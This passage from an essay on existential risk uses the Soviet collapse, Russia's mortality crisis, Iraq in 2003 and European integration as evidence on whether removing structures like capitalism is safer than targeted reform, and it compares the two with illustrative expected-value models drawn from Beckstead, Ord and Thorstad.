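Bomb materials were harder to control than bombs. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and the police caught him only by chance. According to a 1994 American embassy cable, which the National Security Archive published, such thefts were possible because Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and on isolating specialists, so the sites had little protection of their own. When the police state weakened, so did this safeguard, although nobody had meant to remove it.

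In July 1993 Russia's two main weapons centres did not pay their staff. Two years later a parliamentary official warned that poverty among weapons designers was endangering the safety of the arsenal.

Many of the biologists who had worked on the secret germ-weapons programme lost their funding as well. Some emigrated. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme to American officials. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union and Japan helped to fund, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 1998 *New York Times* reporters wrote that Iran had offered jobs to Russian biologists and that a few had accepted.

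Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, publishing the results in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so, though scientists who win them may differ in other ways. Russia has never opened its military biological institutes to Western inspectors, so outsiders know much less about what happened to the people and samples there.

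One danger from the Soviet break-up took decades to appear. The break-up turned internal borders into international ones, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, despite the assurances it had given Ukraine in return for giving up its warheads. Russian leaders have since threatened to use nuclear weapons. Someone assessing the break-up in 2000 would have counted the large cuts in warheads that followed it but could not have counted this war.

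### Deaths during the economic transition

The change of economic system was much deadlier at first. Brainerd (2021), in *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union*, reports that men's life expectancy at birth fell from 63.4 years in 1991 to 57.4 in 1994, and women's from 74.2 to 71.1. The crisis mainly killed people of working age, whereas health crises usually hit infants and old people hardest. The death rate among men aged 35 to 44 more than doubled between 1989 and 1994. Estimates of excess deaths in post-communist countries during the 1990s range from about 3.3 million to 7 million.

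Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed the speed of privatisation for the rise in deaths. They compared post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002, and counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for income, price and trade reforms, starting conditions and other differences, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate of men aged 15 to 59 (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). They suggested that unemployment partly explained this link, since mass privatisation was also associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. The link with mortality was not statistically significant in countries where more than 45 per cent of people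 belonged to a social organisation.

The finding that mass privatisation raised post-communist mortality did not hold up well when others re-analysed the data. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), Earle and Gehlbach recoded the main variable to match the original article's description of it, allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths, and controlled for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it. In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), they found no sign that privatisation raised mortality across Russian regions and little support for the unemployment explanation. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski also rejected the claim in their re-analysis, *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*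 (2010).

Stuckler, King and McKee then joined a larger team that collected better data. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) studied 20 Russian towns that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, the employer had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years. The researchers matched these with ten similar towns where the employer had transferred less than half. They gathered data on more than 38,000 people by asking residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, the death rate among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the rapidly privatised towns than in the others, with a confidence interval of 1 to 26 per cent.

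This design is more convincing than a comparison of countries. The two groups of towns had similar mortality from 1985 to 1991, before any privatisation, and there was no difference in mortality among relatives who had lived elsewhere in the 1990s. However, many people were recalling events from over twenty years earlier, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. A 13 per cent difference is also small next to a doubling of deaths among men in early middle age. If the study is right, fast privatisation made the crisis worse, but men in slowly privatised towns also faced most of the increase in mortality.

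Researchers broadly agree that heavy drinking and stress caused many of the deaths, but they disagree about why people drank more. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, point to a campaign in the late 1980s that cut alcohol production, raised prices and, by their estimate, prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. After it ended, some of the drinkers it had saved died, and deaths rose most in the regions where people had drunk the most before the campaign. On this account, much of the crisis would have happened even if the Soviet Union had survived.

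Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reply in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* that the pattern disappears when they exclude the Russian Far East, and that middle-aged Hungarian men also died in greater numbers although Hungary had no such campaign. Lawrence King co-wrote both this paper and the 2009 article, so the 2021 paper is not an independent check.

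Whichever side is right about the campaign, the collapse removed a safeguard, the Soviet state's control over the production and sale of alcohol. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how those controls vanished almost overnight, while people were losing their jobs and savings. The real price of vodka fell by 77 per cent between 1990 and 1994, a hazard that nobody planning a market economy would have foreseen. Large Soviet employers had also run clinics, nurseries and housing, and many stopped after privatisation.

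*Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, by Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, links the loss of industrial jobs to male deaths in both Hungary and Russia. Hungary lost more industrial jobs than Russia, but its social and economic policies offset the effect. This suggests that governments can reduce the harm of a transition if they still have the money and staff to do so.

### Fast and gradual reform

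Supporters of fast reform, or "shock therapy", wanted to free prices, open trade and cut subsidies all at once, before opponents could organise. Supporters of gradual reform wanted to keep the old system running while a new one grew beside it. Poland, Russia and China are the usual examples.

| | Poland | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | Freed most prices in 1990 but sold large firms slowly | Freed most prices in 1992 and privatised many large firms by 1994 | Freed farming first, then prices and firms over decades |
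| Workers in farming at the start | About a quarter | About one in seven | About 70 per cent |
| Government | New and democratic, within the old borders | New, in a new state | The Communist Party stayed in power |
| Output | Fell by almost a fifth, then recovered by about 1996 | Fell by about 40 per cent by 1998 | Grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades |

In *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe*, Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994) attribute China's success with gradual reform mostly to its large farm workforce, whereas Russia began with too much industry. If they are right, China's record is a weaker argument for going slowly elsewhere than it looks. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Polish and Russian governments, went further in *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union*, claiming that East Asian gradualism "could not, and did not, work"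 in those regions. His role gave him a reason to defend fast reform, but Vietnam, which freed most prices at once in 1989 and kept growing, supports part of his case.

The economist Vladimir Popov thinks supporters of shock therapy and gradualism argued about the wrong thing. His paper *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism* (2000) compared 28 economies and found that starting conditions, such as the level of development and distortions in industry and trade, explained over 60 per cent of the differences in performance. Once he allowed for these, the extent of liberalisation made no significant difference. Adding inflation and the strength of state institutions raised the share explained to over 85 per cent. The exact percentages mean little, because a model with several variables will usually fit quite well when there are so few countries.

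His main idea does fit the cases in the table. Poland and Russia both freed prices quickly, but the Polish state kept collecting taxes and paying pensions, and foreign governments forgave half of what it owed them. In *Putting the Success Stories of the Postcommunist World into a Broader Perspective*, Popov (2009) argues that cutting government spending as a share of the economy did little harm to state institutions in China but was ruinous in Russia. Popov also notes that slow reformers such as Belarus and Uzbekistan were among the countries whose output held up best between 1989 and 2004. Both have authoritarian governments whose statistics are hard to check, and most opponents of capitalism would not want either as a model.

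Peter Murrell, another economist, doubts that anyone can carry out a sudden plan as written. In *What is Shock Therapy?*, he concludes that reformers in both Poland and Russia failed to bypass existing political and social forces. In Russia, managers and well-connected businessmen ended up with many of the firms that vouchers were supposed to spread among the public. A plan to do the opposite and abolish private ownership would face the same difficulty, because the people who already hold power would be best placed to run whatever came next.

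### Iraq in 2003

An American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq in April 2003. In May, Paul Bremer, the American official in charge of the occupation, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The ban removed tens of thousands of people from their jobs, including many teachers and administrators. The dissolutions left several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Bremer planned a new army of about 40,000, which would take two years to build.

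He later argued that there was no army left to dissolve, because the soldiers had gone home and looters had stripped their bases. He also thought Kurds and Shia Muslims would never trust the old army. Both points have some merit, but his predecessor had planned to recall many of the soldiers and pay them to do reconstruction work, and the order ended that plan. The occupation authorities agreed to pay the soldiers regular stipends only after weeks of protests.

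Some dangerous material disappeared before the orders, when the government fell and the invading force had too few troops to guard the government's sites. Looters entered the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, where villagers emptied barrels of uranium compounds to store water in them. About 340 tonnes of high explosive that international inspectors had sealed went missing from another site, which was unguarded.

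The insurgency that followed recruited many former soldiers, and the violence had killed well over 100,000 civilians by the end of 2011. Former Iraqi officers later helped to lead Islamic State, which captured Mosul in 2014 and used mustard gas. According to the American military, one of Islamic State's chemical weapons engineers had worked at a chemical weapons plant under Saddam Hussein. Russia's weapons scientists, by contrast, had an international centre that tried to employ them.

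The invasion of Iraq ended a government that had gassed Kurdish civilians and Iranian soldiers in the 1980s. But American inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, so removing the government eliminated less danger than the invaders had expected.

Dissolving an army does not always lead to this. The American occupation abolished Japan's armed forces in 1945 but governed through the existing ministries and police and kept the emperor as a figurehead. Japanese commanders also told their troops to obey the surrender. In Iraq, the occupiers removed the army, the top of the civil service and the ruling party within weeks, and had almost nobody left to govern through.

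### From coal and steel to shared sovereignty

Western European governments started with a single industry, coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German production under a joint authority that other countries could join. Armies needed both materials, so a country that did not control its own supply could hardly prepare for war in secret. Schuman wanted war between France and Germany to become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed a treaty in 1951. It created a High Authority, which could fine companies and set production quotas in a crisis, and a court that could overrule the Authority. The treaty left the mines and steelworks with their existing owners and did not abolish national armies.

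The shared powers then grew. In 1957 the six agreed to create a common market and a nuclear agency, Euratom. The court ruled in 1964 that European law takes precedence over national law. In the 1980s governments accepted more majority voting, so a country could be bound by a decision it had voted against, and many later gave up their currencies. Euratom resembles a small Baruch Plan. By treaty it formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries, and its inspectors check them. But its safeguards do not cover material for military use, and France built its own bomb.

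The political theorist David Mitrany had recommended something like this in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought governments would reject a world constitution but might let international agencies run functions such as railways or disease control. Each agency would have only the powers its task required. As people came to depend on these agencies, war would become harder to organise, without any state having to abolish itself. Mitrany distrusted regional unions, which he feared would become larger states with the same rivalries.

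Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, revised the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He expected technical cooperation to spread through "spillover" rather than by itself. Joint control of one sector would work badly until governments extended it to another. For example, a common market in coal means little if railways charge more for coal that crosses a border, so the High Authority had to deal with railway rates too. Companies, unions and officials would then lobby the new centre and want it to have more power. In Haas's view, the complementarity that can defeat a partial reform would push this one forward.

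Critics doubt that the process can reach the subjects that matter most. Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that governments will share control of trade and farming but not of defence and foreign policy, where a mistake could end their independence. The French parliament had already rejected a joint European army in 1954. A decade later President de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from European meetings for months, partly to block majority voting. Haas concluded in the 1970s that his theory had predicted too much. Andrew Moravcsik later argued that governments had pooled powers mainly because their exporters and farmers gained from it, so they remained in charge.

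The record supports much of what the critics say. More than seventy years after the coal and steel treaty, members still command their own armies, and Britain left the union in 2020. It is also unclear how much integration contributed to peace. Western Europe had American troops, a common Soviet enemy and mostly democratic governments, any of which might have prevented another war between France and Germany. The case does show that states can accept lasting limits on their independence without conquest or collapse, though they began with coal and steel and have not yet accepted such limits on nuclear weapons.

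### Whether planned replacement would be safer

None of these cases removed a structure from the whole world. When the Soviet Union ended, the system of states remained and did much to contain the danger. Russia took the warheads, the United States paid for dismantling them, and Western employers could hire some of the scientists. If the system of states itself broke down, there would be no outside government to help. Outside structures also helped the economic transition, since Poland could sell its goods to capitalist neighbours. The past collapses Kemp describes are even less informative, because those societies had no warheads or germ collections to lose.

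The cases are also a poor sample, because people write more about Iraq than about peaceful removals, such as the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the old structures had stayed. A surviving Soviet Union might have kept its huge arsenal and its secret germ-weapons programme, and Saddam Hussein might have started another war. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet break-up added a one-off 2 per cent chance of nuclear war but cut the yearly chance from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The benefit would have outweighed the added risk after about seven years.

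Those who favour removal can fairly object that most of this evidence concerns collapse, conquest or haste. Wright wanted new economic forms to grow while the old ones still worked, and Deudney wanted states to bind one another by agreement. For them, European integration and South Africa are much closer precedents than Iraq. South Africa's white minority government dismantled six nuclear bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, three years before the elections that ended its rule. Because it had dealt with the most dangerous part of the old structure first, nobody had to track down the bombs during the handover.

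This is a good reply, and it means Iraq can't be used to predict what a patient socialist or federalist would bring about. But planners do not fully control the pace. Mikhail Gorbachev set out to reform the Soviet Union, not end it. In a referendum he held in March 1991, about three-quarters of voters in the nine republics that took part chose to keep a reformed union, according to the official results, but the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year.

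The transition risk of a gradual plan therefore has to include the chance that it stops being gradual. Suppose a slow replacement carries a 0.5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it stays on course and 10 per cent if it turns into a collapse. If the chance of collapse is one in five, the overall risk is 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the risk when the plan stays on course.

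## How the strategies are compared

Whether a transition risk of 2.4 per cent is worth accepting depends on how much danger the new structure would remove and what people could achieve by putting the same effort elsewhere. Philosophers and grant-makers have methods for such comparisons, but they mostly use them to choose between projects much smaller than ending capitalism.

### Broad and targeted efforts

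Comparisons usually start from the scale of broad to targeted efforts set out in Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Stopping an asteroid is targeted, because its supporters know which disaster they want to prevent, while better education for talented young people is broad, because it would affect the distant future mostly through ripple effects that nobody can foresee. In a talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), Beckstead described the choice more simply as one between preparing for specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes.

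This scale does not match the choice between reform and removal very well. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates the number of steps between an action and its result from the number of different paths by which the action could help. Some of the strategies fit into a table like this:

| | One main path | Many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps** | Stronger containment in a virus laboratory | A food reserve for use after any global disaster |
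| **Many steps** | A treaty banning one weapon | Replacing capitalism |

A strategy is more likely to succeed when it has more paths to success and fewer steps. Replacing capitalism could reduce risk in many ways, but nearly all of them depend on first ending the owners' dominance. If that step fails, most of them become unavailable at once.

The main argument for broad efforts is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. He could not usefully draft designs for a telephone, but he could become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who tries to prevent the end of humanity and spends his life studying the Devil.

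Ord replies that the comparison is misleading because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century. An Englishman in 1500 had no such technologies to study. Ord seems right about the next few decades, but people today may be as badly placed to guess the dangers of 2300 as that Englishman was to guess ours. Beckstead himself has become less sceptical about targeted changes, according to *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017).

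It can also be hard to tell whether a broad change helps at all. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation about faster development. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity got through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. That would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, which adds 100 years to the expected length of civilisation if it could otherwise last ten billion years. But Beckstead accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years. He thinks the effect is probably large, but he isn't sure whether it is good or bad. Anyone who proposes to replace a main structure of society has the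 same difficulty, since the change would affect nearly everything.

### Scale, tractability and neglect

Grant-makers often judge a problem by its scale (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much of it extra work would solve) and its neglectedness (how little other people are already doing about it).

Suppose two problems are equally important, and doubling the money spent on either would solve the same share of it. The first receives $100 million a year and the second $1 trillion. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 1 per cent and on the second by 0.0001 per cent, so it does about 10,000 times as much good when spent on the first. Ord points out that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He concludes that even people who disagree somewhat about which kind is better should now put more money into targeted work.

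This is a good argument against giving the next $1 million to ordinary schooling as a way of preventing extinction. It is weaker against removal, because much of the broad spending goes to schools and hospitals, and few people try to replace capitalism or sovereign states to prevent extinction. However, socialists have been trying to end capitalism for other reasons for well over a century, so the goal is not neglected and has proved difficult.

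The method also assumes that benefits grow fairly smoothly with effort. A government that buys half as many protective masks still protects some people, but a partly built world government may protect nobody. Partly removing a structure can still help if each step is useful by itself, as when a state takes over one dangerous industry. Otherwise, a supporter has to estimate the chance that extra effort will make the whole project succeed, which is much harder than estimating the value of more masks.

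### Hazards that nobody has foreseen

Targeted reform also requires knowing what to target. Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 30 that human-made hazards nobody has yet foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. This equals his estimate for engineered pandemics and is about a fifth of his total estimated risk.

Like Ord's other figures, this one is a judgement, meant only to give the right order of magnitude. Even that is hard to defend here, because experts can count warheads and laboratories but not dangers that nobody has imagined. *The Precipice Revisited* reviews how four of the biggest risks had changed over about five years, but nobody could do this for an unforeseen risk.

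Still, an estimate of zero would be worse. Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 as safer refrigerants, but scientists did not identify the danger to the ozone layer until 1974. A list of known hazards will not include the next such surprise, which could be deadlier.

The possibility of unforeseen hazards favours changes that help against many hazards, such as food reserves and good institutions, which Schmidt and Juijn call an all-purpose good. It might also favour removing a structure that keeps producing new dangers, but removal can itself create unforeseen hazards, such as cheap vodka in Russia. A hazard that nobody foresees today may still give some warning later. Governments had thirteen years between the discovery that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the ozone treaty, which was enough time for a targeted reform. Broad preparation is most valuable against hazards that would give governments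 only weeks to respond.

### Whether the dangers share one source

Removal would be much more attractive if all the major hazards had the same cause. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, set out how the world's economic, social and political connections contribute to catastrophes, for which they suggest the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold. Their framework has four parts:

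- **Hazards** are the events or processes that could directly lead to a catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.
- **Amplification** is the process that makes the damage larger than the direct impact. When one container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars.
- **Vulnerability** is how badly a society would suffer from a given hazard. Arnscheidt and colleagues think it has grown because the world is more connected, relies on fewer crops and suppliers, and depends on technology that no single person understands.
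- **Latent risk** is a danger that stays dormant until circumstances change. If people cooled the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere and then suddenly stopped, it would warm very quickly. After a collapse, survivors might also be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had used up the fossil fuels that were easy to reach.

Connections often make small failures less likely and large ones more likely. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

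The framework shows that people can reduce risk without removing a hazard or a main structure. For instance, they could grow more kinds of staple crops or keep backups for critical infrastructure. Arnscheidt and colleagues also recommend looking for "leverage points", where a change has an unusually large effect. They warn that any new system for governing this complexity becomes part of it and could make things worse.

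In their account, the nearest thing to a shared source is selection at lower levels. Companies survive by making money and governments by keeping power, even when their methods endanger everyone else. Fossil fuel companies profit from extraction, and farms and ports profit from efficiency that leaves them without reserves. But this selection also occurs in ecosystems, so no society could abolish it. People can only change which behaviour succeeds, as the ozone treaty's trade rules did.

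Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer and speaker, makes the stronger claim that the major hazards have a common origin, an idea for which he has popularised the term "metacrisis". In his talks and interviews, he mainly blames rivalry in which one side gains at another's expense, combined with increasingly powerful technology. This resembles Kaczynski's theory of competition, but Schmachtenberger wants people to learn to coordinate without a collapse or an oppressive central power. The related term "polycrisis" describes crises that make one another worse, even if their causes are entirely separate.

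Evidence that the dangers rise and fall with the strength of their supposed source would better support the claim. Finding something they have in common is not enough. They all depend on writing, for example, but nobody would abolish writing to prevent them. After the rivalry between the superpowers eased, the number of nuclear warheads fell by more than four-fifths, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than half. Schmachtenberger could answer that commercial rivalry increased in those years. That may be true, but he would need to say how to measure rivalry before looking at the results, or the theory could explain any outcome.

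If a shared source keeps producing dangers, suppressing one should lead to another of similar size. This happened to some extent when companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, but HFCs did much less harm than CFCs would have done without the Montreal Protocol. Some hazards also seem to arise with little rivalry. The Australian scientists who made the deadly mousepox virus, for example, were trying to control mice.

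The source would also have to explain a large part of each risk. If rivalry were responsible for 20 per cent of every risk on Ord's list, ending it would cut his total of one in six by 20 per cent, while halving the risk from AI alone would cut the total by about 30 per cent. Rivalry probably explains much more than 20 per cent of the risk from nuclear weapons, so the claim is partly right. But the evidence does not show that one source explains most of the total risk. If the source is rivalry in general, ending capitalism or sovereign states would remove only one form of it.

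### A comparison over one century

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 10 per cent. The expected gain from a strategy, in percentage points, is

*gain* = *risk* × *share addressed* × *size of cut* × *chance of success* − *transition risk*

Targeted reform addresses 70 per cent of the risk and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it cuts that part of the risk by 30 per cent. It carries no transition risk, so the expected gain is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.05 points.

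Removing a main structure addresses 80 per cent of the risk and halves that part, so success lowers the risk by 4 points. The attempt adds 0.5 points of transition risk whether or not it succeeds.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted reform | 50% | 1.05 points |
| Removal | 5% | −0.3 points |
| Removal | 12.5% | 0 |
| Removal | 20% | 0.3 points |
| Removal | 40% | 1.1 points |

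Trying to remove the structure makes the world more dangerous if the chance of success is 5 per cent. It equals targeted reform at about 39 per cent and is barely better at 40 per cent, although success would do nearly twice as much good as a successful targeted reform.

That threshold depends heavily on the transition risk. Removal needs only about a 26 per cent chance of success if there is no transition risk, but about 76 per cent if the risk is 2 points. Evidence from past removals suggests that this risk varies greatly with how the change happens, so a revolution and a slow growth of cooperatives would need different figures.

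The loss at 5 per cent also depends on assuming that a failed attempt is as dangerous as a successful one. That may be fair for a failed uprising, but a political party that never wins an election adds very little danger. If the transition risk arises only when the structure is replaced, a 5 per cent chance of removal is worth about 0.18 points. That is still much less than targeted reform offers, but campaigning for removal would no longer be harmful in itself.

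### Thorstad's argument about lasting change

The one-century model ignores everything after 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, analyses a model by Ord that includes later centuries. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, that the risk of extinction is always *r* per century, and that nothing has value after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives

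*value of the future* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent, the future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity probably will not last long. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999*v*.

If people cut the 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, but only for this century, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* for one century gains *fv*, whatever the original risk was. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth no more than halving a 2 per cent risk, because the higher risk continues in later centuries and makes surviving this one less valuable.

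If people instead cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the future is worth *v* × 0.82/0.18, or about 4.56*v*. The gain is about 0.56*v*, more than five times the gain from one safer century. The cut does not have to last forever to produce most of this gain, since humanity would probably be extinct within five centuries anyway. A cut lasting that long would gain about 0.35*v*.

Thorstad argues against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than causes such as reducing poverty. His model also seems to support the case for replacing a main structure of society, because people who want to do this expect to reduce risk permanently. But a targeted reform can also last, and a new structure can fail, as Soviet central planning did after about sixty years. The next table applies Thorstad's model to the invented strategies from the one-century model, with a risk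 of 10 per cent in every century and the same one-off transition risk.

| Strategy | Gain if the change lasts one century | Gain if it lasts for good |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted reform, 50% chance | 0.105*v* | 1.33*v* |
| Removal, 5% chance | −0.03*v* | 0.28*v* |
| Removal, 40% chance | 0.11*v* | 2.60*v* |

How long each change lasts can reverse the result. Removal with only a 5 per cent chance of success beats targeted reform if the new structure lasts permanently and the reform lasts one century. But if only the reform lasts, it is worth about twelve times as much as removal with a 40 per cent chance of success. If both last, removal needs about a 21 per cent chance of success to match reform. Lasting change of either kind therefore does better in these calculations. Whether removal lasts longer than reform has to be judged from historical evidence, and no treaty or economic system has yet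 been tested over centuries for its ability to keep existential risk down.

A temporary safeguard is worth much more if the present danger is also temporary. Many people who fear a catastrophe soon also expect humanity to become much safer if it survives, a view that Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk stayed at 20 per cent, because the survivors can expect a very long future. Permanently cutting the later risk by a tenth would be worth more, about 89*v*, but the cut would have to last for something like a thousand centuries.

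Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported. One reply is that the hypothesis does not have to be likely, since even a one in ten chance that it is true would make a one-century cut in risk worth about 2*v*, some twenty times its value in the simple model. This reply is strong if the chance is that high, but nobody has a good way to measure that chance.

### What the models leave out

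All the probabilities in these models are guesses, and removal has been tried far less often than targeted reform. One person might give replacing capitalism a 5 per cent chance of success this century and another 40 per cent, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The models are more useful for finding out which disagreements would change the choice of strategy. For example, two people who put the chance of successful removal at 10 and 30 per cent would both choose targeted reform if they accepted the other figures in the one-century model.

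The strategies also affect each other. If targeted reform succeeds first, it lowers the risk from 10 to 7.9 per cent. Removal then lowers it by 3.16 percentage points instead of 4, because there is less risk left to remove, so the two are partial substitutes. But some movement away from capitalism might make targeted reform more likely to succeed, if weaker owners were less able to block a safety law. A bitter fight over property could make reform less likely to succeed if it distracted the government and drove away laboratory inspectors. Treating the strategies as separate ignores these effects and may wrongly suggest that a society has to choose only one.

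The comparison also depends on timing. Suppose half of this century's risk falls in the next 30 years, and removal takes all 30. A successful removal would lower the risk by 2 points instead of 4, and would need about a 78 per cent chance of success to match a targeted reform that took effect immediately. If most of the risk comes after 2060, the delay would reduce the benefit of removal much less.

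People who are unsure which theory is right can also gain by choosing reversible steps. Suppose there is an even chance that a structure is the main source of danger. Removing it everywhere would lower the risk by 4 points if so and raise it by 2 points if not, an expected gain of 1 point. If one country could try the change first and show whether it works, the others would copy it only if it did, for an expected gain of 2 points. The trial is worthwhile as long as waiting for the result adds less than 1 point of risk, assuming that the trial is safe.

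Real trials are less informative, since a change in one country cannot show what would happen if every country changed. Some changes are also much easier to undo than others. A government can sell a nationalised vaccine company back to private owners, but it cannot easily restore an army or a tax office after the staff have left. Targeted steps can also be irreversible. If the United States and Russia destroyed their smallpox samples, they could not use them to test a new vaccine. A scientist who published instructions for making a dangerous virus could never withdraw them.
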